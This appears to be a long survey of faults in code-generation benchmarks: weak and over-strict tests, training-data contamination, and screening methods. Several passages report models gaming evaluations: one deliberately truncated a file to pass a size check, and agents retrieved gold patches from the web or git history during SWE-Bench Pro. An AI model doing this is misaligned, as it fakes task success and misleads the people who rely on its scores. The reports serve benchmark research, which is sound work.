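Programming contest organisers write thorough tests to separate correct programs from incorrect ones, but contest websites often don't publish all of those tests, so a scraped copy may have only a few of them. APPS, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced in 2021, has 10,000 problems from these and similar sites.

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues measured how often accepted programs were wrong. From each of several datasets, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. Of these programs, 60% were wrong on APPS, 62% on the first version of CodeContests, which they were building themselves, and 30% on HumanEval.

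These rates are much higher than those for GPT-4 and ChatGPT above, but the model had up to a million attempts per CodeContests problem, 10,000 on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. With so many attempts, some wrong program is much more likely to pass the tests. The rates are therefore weak evidence about single attempts, and they are not enough to conclude that contest tests are twice as bad as HumanEval's.

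To improve CodeContests, the researchers altered existing test inputs and ran 30 correct human submissions on each new input. They kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. Wrenn and colleagues used a similar method in the classroom, but here the alternative solutions came from the contest archive. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to 204, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

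The new tests were less effective at catching slow programs. Contest problems usually have a time limit, and 46% of the accepted programs were still either wrong or too slow. Small changes to a short input rarely produce an input large enough to expose an inefficient method.

Altered inputs can also break a rule in the problem statement and cause correct programs to be rejected. In *CodeContests+* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues used language models to write new tests for the same problems and compared the verdicts with the known results of 1.72 million submissions. The new tests were more accurate, and the largest gain was in accepting correct programs, too many of which the earlier tests had evidently rejected.

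### Repository tasks

Generating extra tests is harder for a repository task because the input may be a whole project in a particular state, and there is usually only one human-written solution to compare with. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read each project in SWE-bench and write additional tests. It found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that the original tests had accepted. After correction, 18 entries changed rank on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks, and 11 changed rank on the one for SWE-bench Verified.

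PatchDiff, a tool by Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), generates tests on which a model's patch and the gold patch behave differently. It found such differences in 29.6% of the accepted patches from three systems. But a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be a valid fix. The researchers inspected patches that differed and judged only 28.6% of them certainly wrong, which works out to about 8% of all accepted patches.

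*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives the largest estimate. As Aggarwal and Hu describe it, the method first adds tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. It then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to reject them. These patches serve the same purpose as mutants but can imitate much more complicated mistakes.

| | UTBoost's tests | SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in score on SWE-bench Verified | 0.70 points | 14.56 points |
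| Correlation between old and new rankings (1 = same order) | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. All 30 submissions changed rank. The leading agent, TRAE, dropped to fifth, and Bloop rose from 25th to 14th. However, most of the better submissions stayed in the upper part of the table, as the correlation of 0.82 between the original and new results indicates. When many submissions have similar scores, even a small change in score can change a submission's rank.

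*SWE-ABS* describes the rejected patches as incorrect, which assumes that the added tests are fair. Wrenn and colleagues' experience shows that this assumption can fail badly when a single solution is the standard for the tests. PatchDiff's lower figure of about 8% is some reason for caution, although PatchDiff covered different submissions and may have missed more bugs. The true rate of false accepts for these submissions is probably between 8% and 20%. The rate may differ for the newest models, since the best submission in the SWE-ABS study scored 78.8%, well below today's leading scores.

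The same method also found gaps in SWE-Bench Pro, despite the extra human-written text in its prompts. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 Pro items (65%), compared with 251 of 500 Verified items (50%). Scores on the Pro items fell by an average of 16.46 points.

### Whether scraping is to blame

Scraping can't be the main cause of weak tests, because weak tests also occur in sets where people wrote every item. Tests by experienced instructors accepted many wrong programs on assignments they had taught for years, and HumanEval has weak tests even though its problems were written specifically for testing models. In both cases, the test writers had the difficult task of predicting mistakes others would make.

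The measured rates don't show which source has the weakest tests, because they come from different programs, different numbers of attempts and extra tests of very different strength. On SWE-bench Verified, replacing UTBoost's tests with SWE-ABS's made the average drop about 20 times as large. A fair comparison would need equally thorough new tests for each source and the same models run on every source.

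Scraping can still make the problem worse when it omits good tests, such as a contest's unpublished tests or an instructor's hidden ones. The source also affects how easy the tests are to repair. A short function with clearly defined inputs is cheap to test thoroughly. At Berkeley, the servers that ran 1,000 games on each of the 173,468 saved programs cost $7.53. Courses and contests also have many independent solutions, which help distinguish a missed bug from an unfair test. For a repository task, builders usually have only the gold patch, and someone has to decide whether each new test is fair to other solutions.

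## What happens when differently built sets are compared

Fault counts from separate studies are hard to compare because each study counts different kinds of faults. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) avoids this problem by running one automatic check on several benchmarks with differently written prompts. The check looks for tests that depend on a name, a file path or an exact value that the prompt doesn't give. Ding calls this mismatch a *specification-oracle gap*. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right.

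### Names the prompt doesn't give

Ding's check is a *static audit*, which analyzes the tests without running them. It finds and classifies every name, path and fixed value that a scored test relies on. The input name `nums` in the earlier `largest_even` example is this kind of dependency.

On held-out examples, 89.2% of the audit's flags were correct (its precision), and it flagged 92.9% of the real cases (its recall). For every 100 real cases, it would flag about 93 and add 11 false alarms. The total of 104 is close to the true count of 100, so the audit is reasonable for comparing benchmarks, even though it will misjudge some individual tests. It may still overstate the number of affected tasks, because one false alarm among a task's many tests can mark the whole task as affected.

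The most detailed results are for SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 milestones, at least one test required a name or path that the prompt did not state and an agent could not infer from it. Build units (groups of files that compile together) with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

Units that need new names might also be harder in other ways, so Ding withheld a single hidden name from the otherwise correct reference solution. The unit's tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases, so a missing name is enough to cause a failure by itself.

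The affected units still passed in 19.4% of runs. Some of these units were probably false alarms, and in others the agent may have guessed the name or remembered it from the original project.

The order of agents on the leaderboard didn't change when Ding removed the affected tests, presumably because most agents had been losing points on the same ones. But scores within individual repositories shifted, and the affected tests had given an advantage to agents that reproduce the original project's names. The leaderboard is probably still a good way to choose an agent, but it understates how often the agents write working code.

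Across four further benchmarks, the gap affected a third or more of the tasks when the prompts were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. This makes sense, because release notes tell users what has changed, and users rarely need to know a function's internal name. The evidence comes from only a few benchmarks, which probably differ in other ways too, and Ding says only that prevalence "appears to follow construction". Still, the evidence suggests that tests from public projects can be fair if somebody makes sure the prompt covers them.

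*E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from scratch, is designed to match tests to prompts from the start. The hidden tests are written first and the prompt afterwards. Every behaviour that the tests check must appear in the prompt or follow from a standard convention, and the tests must check every behaviour that the prompt describes. In the notation used earlier, B(T) and B(P) become the same set if the rule is applied perfectly, which rules out both over-strict and weak tests. A model reviewer then checks the match without seeing the reference code, so it can't mistake that code's implementation choices for requirements. Coding agents also attempt each task, and their failures are studied for faults that the reviewer missed.

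Screening doesn't always work as well as Ding's result suggests. Aggarwal and Hu used the same model judges to check two benchmarks for over-strict tests. The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, which developers had screened, and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro, where people had added requirements to the prompts.

Aggarwal and Hu probably found higher rates because they looked for more than missing names. Their judges listed everything the tests require of a fix and marked each requirement as settled by the prompt, settled by convention or existing code, or open. They counted a test as over-strict if they could describe a reasonable, correct fix that would fail it, even if they expected most developers to make the choice the test requires. In one of their examples, the issue shows a bug through `Report.render()`, but the test calls `Formatter.format_cell()` directly. A developer could fix the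 report without changing what `format_cell()` returns. If both functions already exist, no name is missing, and an audit like Ding's could easily accept the test.

### Datacurve's comparison of DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro

In May 2026 the company Datacurve published a direct comparison between a scraped set and its own purpose-written benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source repositories. According to Epoch AI, the tasks are original and were never submitted to the projects. Each has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does, regardless of how it is implemented.

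Datacurve took 30 tasks from DeepSWE and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro, had models attempt each one several times, and asked another model to judge the results. The judge disagreed with the grader on 32% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts but only 1.4% of the DeepSWE attempts.

For SWE-Bench Pro, Datacurve reported 8.5% false accepts and 24% false rejects. If the overall rate of disagreement is 32%, these figures must be shares of all attempts, because they add up to about that total. Press reports treated them as conditional rates, meaning that the grader passes 8.5% of wrong programs and fails 24% of correct ones. Under that reading, the overall rate would be a weighted average of the two figures, so it could not exceed 24%.

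The difference matters because the conditional rates are much higher. Suppose the grader passed half of the attempts:

| Per 100 attempts | Judge says correct | Judge says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| Grader fails | 24 | 26 |

In this example, the grader fails 24 of the 65.5 correct programs (37%) and passes 8.5 of the 34.5 wrong ones (25%). Using the judge's verdicts instead would raise the average score by 15.5 points, whatever the pass rate. If those verdicts were correct, SWE-Bench Pro substantially underrated the models in Datacurve's sample.

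The comparison is less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because repeated attempts at a task often fail for the same reason. The uncertainty depends mostly on the number of tasks, which is 30. If ten bad tasks caused all the disagreements, for instance, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad tasks would run from 19% to 51%. Even 19% is far above 1.4%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the benchmarks.

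Bias is a bigger concern, because Datacurve designed the comparison and was promoting its own benchmark. Model judges can also be unreliable. Szych and Schwerk discuss a study in which the accuracy of such judges varied greatly between software tasks, and only two people supplied the human scores for comparison.

In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts, across 30 tasks, from an automatic grader that gives written reasons for its decisions. They rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were false rejects, on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the merged patch, such as item priorities. So replacing tests with a grader that reads code doesn't remove the problem of unstated details. If Datacurve's judge had the reference solutions and made the same mistake, it would have agreed with over-strict tests, and the 24% would be too low.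 If it accepted plausible code too easily, the 24% would be too high.

Other evidence supports Datacurve's criticism of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard many tasks. The 30% is a share of tasks and the 32% is a share of attempts, so their similarity means little, but the faults are clearly common.

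The 1.4% for DeepSWE is less convincing, because a judge and a grader can agree either when both are right or when both have missed the same mistake. Telling these cases apart requires tests that neither used.

### An outside audit of DeepSWE

Yao and colleagues wrote such tests for accepted programs from DeepSWE and four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Their system, TestJack, has one model list the prompt's requirements, look for any that the program may violate, and write tests for them. TestJack keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the program fails it. A second model then rejects any test that checks for something the prompt doesn't require.

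TestJack found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 accepted programs (34.4%). Counting these programs as failures lowered the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Three of the five benchmarks, including DeepSWE, had been designed to avoid weak tests.

One DeepSWE task asks for an interpreter to support assignment to a list in steps, including backwards. For example, `a[::-1] = a` should reverse `a`, turning `[1, 2, 3]` into `[3, 2, 1]`. An accepted program changed the list while still reading from it. It copied the 1 to the last position, then read that 1 back instead of the original 3, which gives `[1, 2, 1]`. The official tests missed this because they only assigned separate lists, as in `a[::-2] = [50, 30, 10]`.

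Another program deliberately exploited a gap in its test. The task involved saving compressed snapshots, and the test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. The model wrote code that cut bytes off the end of its file to make it small enough, and added a comment that it was forcing the size down. This made the compressed file invalid, but the test only compared lengths.

These cases show that purpose-written tests can accept wrong programs. The 34.4% figure is an average across all five benchmarks, so it doesn't give DeepSWE's own error rate. TestJack may also have rejected some correct programs, because it checks each new test against only one reference solution. In Wrenn and colleagues' classroom study, checking against one solution let many unfair tests through. The second model's review should catch some unfair tests in TestJack, but that model can also make mistakes.

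Yao and colleagues also classed 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts (26%) as underspecified, meaning that the prompt only hints at behaviour that the reference implements and no official test checks. The official tests don't reject programs over these gaps, so the finding is compatible with Datacurve's claim that DeepSWE rarely rejects correct code. Datacurve's claim about wrong programs is much harder to believe, because two models given the same prompt can easily fail to handle the same unusual input.

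Writing problems specifically for a test set seems to help more against false rejects (correct solutions that fail the tests) than against false accepts (incorrect solutions that pass). An author who writes both the prompt and the tests can check that each requirement appears in both, but this doesn't help the author foresee other people's mistakes.

### What coursework represents

A clean test set can still be a poor sample of the work people want models to do. JuICe allows an unusually close comparison because its coursework and scraped examples both come from Python notebooks on GitHub. The coursework prompts are longer, and their solutions rely more often on variables or functions from earlier cells.

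Agashe and colleagues found that 29% of the coursework solutions draw on at least two earlier cells, compared with 20% of the scraped ones. This is surprising, since one might expect homework to consist of isolated exercises. Both kinds have nearly the same number of cells above the answer (about 28 and 30), so the coursework doesn't rely on earlier cells more because it has more of them. Assignments often load data at the beginning and then ask a series of questions about it, which probably explains much of the difference.

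Coursework tests the use of context at least as well as scraped notebooks do, but its prompts are less typical of everyday use. One ordinary notebook in the JuICe paper has the text "Create and train the model" above a cell that trains a decision tree, a model that classifies data by applying a series of tests. A reader has to look at the notebook's title to know which model to create. By contrast, one coursework prompt is an instruction to create a histogram, use the default settings and add the label. In a sample of 50 prompts, 16% matched the code line by line like this, although 43% described only the general goal.

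A model that does well with a teacher's wording may do worse with the short notes that programmers write for themselves. This limits what a coursework score can predict, though it doesn't make the coursework labels wrong. In the scraped examples, some of the short prompts don't contain enough information for anyone to answer.

The subject matter is narrow too. In a sample of 50 solutions from the coursework, most of the code explored data or trained machine-learning models, and another 13% drew plots. Agashe and colleagues didn't report the same breakdown for the scraped notebooks, so it is unclear whether the narrowness comes from teachers' choices or from notebooks in general. Either way, a JuICe score is weak evidence of a model's ability to maintain a web server or a compiler.

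Other kinds of coursework test a wider range of skills. Szych and Schwerk describe a study by McDanel and Novak that gave three models six projects from the Nifty Assignments collection. The models struggled with visual elements and with setting up and deploying software, and a test of isolated functions would not reveal either weakness.

Test sets can also be made more realistic by using companies' private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from production codebases licensed from companies, including work on billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. Eight combinations of model and agent software made 640 attempts in total, or about eight per task for each combination. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But because there are only ten tasks, one unfair grader could lower a score by up to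 10 percentage points.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Scraped repository tasks come from real projects, but benchmarks like SWE-bench grade solutions only by running the projects' tests. In those projects, a maintainer normally also reads a change before merging it, and may ask for clearer names, better tests or a smaller change.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that models with high scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified often write patches that human maintainers wouldn't accept. Such a patch isn't necessarily a false accept in the sense used so far, because a maintainer may reject code that does everything the issue asks. METR's result therefore shows that passing the tests is weak evidence that a project could use the code, but not that the tests are wrong.

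Szych and Schwerk studied the same question with coursework. They had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 build the evolutionary-tree project described earlier and assessed the results with seven tests, a code-quality program and reviews by volunteer developers. The reviewers found many problems that the tests could not, especially with the code's readiness for production.

This gap is partly due to the study's design. The researchers added a requirement that the program be ready for production, with clean and commented code, a README file (a short guide for users) and settings that are easy to change. The seven tests checked only the program's results, so they covered only some of the requirements. With one project and three models, the study can't show how often test results differ from developers' judgments in general. It does show that the problem also occurs outside scraped sets,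 and that a carefully designed assignment can include requirements that no test covers.

### Asking maintainers to write the tasks

FrontierCode is designed to include the maintainer's judgement in its grading. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks for projects they maintain. They produced 150 tasks from 36 repositories and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The tasks are based on real work, including free-form requests and chains of related pull requests, but the maintainers chose them by hand and designed the grading.

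Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are *blockers*, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A program that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check behaviour, while other checks cover things like whether the model changed unrelated files. Any tests the model writes must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the original problem.

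The maintainers also had to test their own graders. They looked for weak tests by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and for over-strict tests by writing a valid solution that differed from the reference and checking that it passed. The second check is especially useful because running the reference solution can't reveal over-strict tests.

For some complex tasks, a language model adjusts the tests to fit the names and wording in the submitted program. This could have let correct solutions to pylint-4551 pass, the SWE-bench item whose tests import `get_annotation`. But the model may also edit the submitted program, so it could fix a real mistake without anyone noticing.

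Cognition's prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because Cognition wants models to infer what the maintainer would want, as a human contributor does. The prompts in *E2E-SWE* instead cover everything the tests check. Complete prompts make grading fairer, but they include decisions a programmer would normally make. When a short prompt leaves those decisions to the model, the grader has to distinguish bad decisions from unusual ones.

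One published task, from a C++ project, asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING()` to be used for every warning message in the code. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, the lines of a single message will end up in different places. The task lists this as a blocker.

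The objection is sensible, and the prompt does say to put all warning logs in the new function. A competent developer could still think the model's version meets the request. The criterion might count as over-strict by Aggarwal and Hu's standard, but it is correct by FrontierCode's. FrontierCode's label records whether this maintainer would merge the change, though another maintainer might decide differently.

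Lu and colleagues, who built FrontierCode, say that it is far more accurate than existing benchmarks, but they make two different claims about the improvement. In their summary, they say that its false positive rate, which counts only false accepts, is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Later they say that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, which also includes false rejects.

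The scores from June 2026 give some idea of where the benchmark separates models. Cognition reports results for all 150 tasks, for the hardest 100 and for the hardest 50. From these, one can estimate the scores on each third, assuming that each model's best reasoning setting was the same throughout:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Middle 50 | about 55% | about 28% |
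| Easiest 50 | about 87% | about 79% |

The two models' scores are close on the easiest tasks and far apart on the middle ones. The hardest 50 tasks produce the most striking scores, but they are also the most likely to have faulty criteria if Cognition judged difficulty by how often models failed. Faults were similarly concentrated among the SWE-bench Verified items that OpenAI's model kept failing. Cognition's review was much more careful, so faults should be far rarer, but a few impossible tasks also affect a score as low as 13.4% more than they would a higher one.

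Cognition doesn't plan to publish the tasks, because future models could train on them. Developers can have their models evaluated, but outside researchers can't inspect the criteria the way Yao and colleagues inspected DeepSWE's tests.

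## Whether models have already seen the answers

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks secret to prevent *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's items or solutions in a model's training data. A model may pass a contaminated item from memory, so even an item with a clear prompt and thorough tests can mislead. *LogitTrace* (2025) notes that outsiders usually can't verify whether an item was in a modern model's training data. Researchers therefore search the few public training sets, prompt models to reproduce items, or compare scores on old and new items.

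### Searching the training text

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public training sets, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP. They compared each solution with every passage of the same length in the relevant files, kept the 500 closest, and ran these through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses. Dolos compares the structure of programs and ignores the names in them.

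They found perfect matches in the Stack for 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions and 20.8% of MBPP's, although the Stack had already gone through a filter meant to remove both benchmarks. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, did far better on the matched MBPP items than on the rest. Those items might simply have been easier, so the researchers also looked at CodeGen-NL, whose training data contained only two of the 104 solutions:

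| Model | 104 MBPP items with solutions in the Stack | Other 396 items |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase (trained on the Stack) | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL (trained on the Pile) | 11.5% | about 22% |

The matched items were harder for CodeGen-NL, so StarCoderBase's advantage is probably due to exposure. The same comparison is not possible with HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack.

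A text search misses any correct solution that differs from the reference solution, and it also produces false matches. One MBPP reference counts the positive numbers in a list, and Dolos gave a perfect similarity score to a program that counts the negative ones. Even a true match doesn't guarantee that the model learned anything useful. StarCoderBase failed an item whose whole solution is `return (N - 1)`, although similar code appeared at least ten times in its training data.

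*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) extended the search to 83 software engineering benchmarks and confirmed 1,530 leaked samples, again using StarCoder because its training data is public. For models with secret training data, researchers can only check whether the answers are available online. *AgentSeal* does this for SWE-Bench Pro and stresses that availability doesn't prove memorisation.

Contamination can also be indirect. Developers often train models on code that other models wrote, and *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) argues that benchmark material can enter training this way. The paper also introduces a set of Python problems, deliberately harder than HumanEval's, on which leading models scored up to 43% worse. Because the problems are harder, the drop alone is weak evidence of contamination.

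### Asking models to recite

A recall test needs no access to the training data. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models an issue and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified items. On issues from other popular projects, no model did better than 53%. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on two Claude models. The models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on two comparable benchmarks.

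Some issues mention the file, but the gap remained when Liang and colleagues excluded those issues. Projects also differ in how predictable their file names are, and knowing where Django keeps its login code is a legitimate skill. The results of a second test are harder to explain without prior exposure. The researchers showed models the code just before a change and asked them to continue it. Depending on the model, the output exactly matched at least one changed passage in the gold patch in 11.7% to 31.6% of items, though a model could guess some of the shorter passages.

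OpenAI automated this kind of questioning for its February 2026 article on SWE-bench Verified. For each item, GPT-5 received the description, reference fix and tests, then had up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced some reference fixes or task text.

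Gemini's is the most convincing of the published examples because it includes details that nobody could work out from an ID. Given only the ID `django__django-11099`, Gemini described the bug (a username check that allowed a line break at the end) and produced the corrected pattern with the right file and line numbers.

Claude quoted a comment from Astropy's code word for word, along with the lines below it. But the gold patch (the reference solution) deletes those lines, so they were in the old version of the project, which every model receives during the test. The question had also described the change. The example shows that Claude had memorised some of Astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had memorised the solution.

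The hint given to GPT-5.2 was that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which nearly gives away the fix. The model added the right check, including a condition on the password that the hint doesn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the check before Django looks for a username under another label, such as an email address, so its version could reject valid logins.

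OpenAI didn't report how many items each model could reproduce. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for a similar test, in which people revealed each issue piece by piece and checked whether the model produced details it hadn't yet been given. Every model showed some sign of recall on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified items, but this includes naming the right file or function, which a model may infer from general knowledge of the project. Models recalled the patch or tests, which is much better evidence, on more than 18%.

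A model that fails a recall test may still have seen the solution and do better on the item as a result. Another check compares the code a model writes during the benchmark with the original. *E2E-SWE*, in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measures the share of 12-token runs in an agent's code that also occur in the reference code. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one, while eight other models never exceeded 50%. Contamination that varies this much between models can distort rankings as well as raise scores.

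### Comparing old items with new ones

A model can't have memorised a problem that appeared after its training data ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 programming contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024, each with its date, so that anyone can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff.

One DeepSeek model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems published in May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, when DeepSeek released its instruction-following models. GPT-4o's scores also dropped on problems published after its stated cutoff. Some of this is noise, because there are only about 18 LeetCode problems a month. But GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months, so the later problems probably weren't much harder. Scores on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly stable, which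 suggests that contamination was mostly limited to LeetCode.

If a model scores lower on problems published after its training cutoff, the drop is hard to interpret without controlling for difficulty. *ELABORATION* (2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 50.6% of contest problems it could have seen and 38.7% of those it couldn't, but the newer problems may have been harder. The comparison also depends on knowing the cutoff, which developers don't always publish.

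Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised existing problems from SWE-bench Verified. Their software renames a project's files, functions and classes, reorders and rewrites some of the code, and rephrases the issue, without changing what the program does. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

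Disguised code may be harder to work with, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of query results. To test this, the researchers disguised 110 items newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 items. That is some evidence that memory matters, but the test is small. The disguise reduced this model's successes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, and the same reduction here would be only four or five items. The model may also know less about the projects in the newer set. If so, its drop on SWE-bench Verified could partly reflect the loss of general familiarity with projects like Django, rather than of memorised answers.

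### When memory makes up for a faulty item

Contamination matters most on items with over-strict tests, because passing them may require information that a model can't work out from the task. In the Django task described earlier, GPT-5.2 recalled the unstated parameter `edit_only`, and its reasoning also included a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

Suppose two models can each fix 80% of the bugs in a benchmark, and 16% of the items require an unstated name. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found at least that share of items to be faulty, though not all the faults involved names. If the first model never guesses the name, it scores 67.2%. If the second has memorized half of the names, it scores 73.6%. The two models are equally good at fixing bugs, but most readers would take the 6.4-point gap as a difference in skill.

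This makes faulty items useful for detecting contamination. Better prompts would also reduce the damage, because a prompt that named `edit_only` would give every model the information. Removing copies of the benchmark from the training data wouldn't be enough, because GPT-5.2 could have learned the name from Django's release notes, which any Django programmer might read.

### Coursework is exposed too

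JuICe could be built because students post their homework on GitHub, though Agashe and colleagues note that students are supposed to submit it to their instructors confidentially. Models are most likely to have seen the dataset's 2,215 in-class exercises, because an exercise was included only if its solution had at least three public copies. Riddell and colleagues cite earlier findings that models are more likely to reproduce text they have seen several times, so these exercises may be especially easy to memorise.

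Teachers also reuse assignments. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (2026) describes a programming project that stayed the same for years and acknowledges that students may have obtained solutions from earlier classes. If those solutions reach a public repository, a model can train on them too.

No published study seems to have directly measured how many course assignments models have memorised. The closest is *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024), which estimates that leaked solutions account for up to 37.4% of a model's performance. However, its exercises are coding challenges written by an online community, and the researchers describe their methods as approximate. It would be better to run the recall tests above on JuICe's items and on new assignments by the same teachers. Until someone does, high scores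 on old coursework are about as suspect as high scores on old GitHub issues.

### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still find it while it works. Besides copying from GitHub, it may be able to use the project's history, which repository benchmarks sometimes include in a `.git` folder. If that history contains later changes, the agent can search them for the gold patch.

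Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewing model concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. Most of these used the web, and 9% of all attempts searched the project's history. In one task from a related benchmark, the agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the test machine had a newer version of the program. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug, so it went looking for the fix.

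Jain then deleted the history before each attempt and blocked the internet except for downloading packages. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It had earlier looked up the fix for about 55% of all items but lost only 14 points, so it could evidently solve most of those items without looking, whether by skill or from memory.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the restrictions changed the order of the models:

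| Model | Open environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The lower three models end up in reverse order. Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro (20.7 points). The rates also depend on the instructions, since agents looked for fixes more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

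The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports the same two kinds of lookup, and the Center's researchers changed their test setup to prevent them. SWE-bench's maintainers have also removed later history from their test environments, but Jain's copies predated that change, and other teams may still be using old copies.

### What the remedies cost

Removing a project's history and restricting internet access takes little effort and should be routine for benchmarks built from old public code. But it makes the task less realistic, because programmers use that history to find out why code looks the way it does. It also has no effect on what a model learned in training.

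Using new items keeps models from having seen the answers in training, but only for a while. All of the original LiveCodeBench problems are now older than the leading models, so this kind of benchmark constantly needs new problems. Each new batch is also small, so its scores are imprecise. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.27% on 110 new items, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 25%. New items can also have the same faults as old ones. LeetCode doesn't publish its hidden tests, so for LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues mostly used test inputs from generators written by GPT-4 Turbo.

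Writing items from scratch, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE, ensures that no solution exists when the benchmark appears. Once published, however, new items can also end up in training data. HumanEval's problems were written to avoid contamination, but three years later Riddell and colleagues found matches for almost a fifth of the solutions. Some may be coincidences, since many programmers write similar short functions. OpenAI recommends putting published items behind a password and adding a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training. Both measures work only if everyone who handles the data cooperates.

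Keeping items private protects them for longer, but then outsiders can't check the labels. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reports 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without describing its contents or how they were reviewed. Independent reviewers could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because they could read the items, so a private set could have the same error rate without outsiders noticing.

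Builders can reduce this drawback by letting independent reviewers inspect a private set under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing items once they retire them. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard, including those for private benchmarks, come with a record of what reviewers checked and removed and what the builders did about leaks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. Anthropic has done something close to providing that second score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the company's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged problems.

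## Whether automatic screening can clean scraped sets

People found most of the faults described so far by reading items one at a time. Careful reading costs about $100 per item, according to an estimate quoted in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), and few builders can afford that for a large scraped set. Software can check an item for a few cents, but it misses some faults and rejects some sound items.

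### What running the tests proves

Nearly every test set built from code changes goes through an *execution filter* like SWE-bench's, which keeps an item only if the reference fix turns at least one failing test into a passing one. This removes items whose project won't install, whose tests never run the changed code, or whose reference fix fails its own tests.

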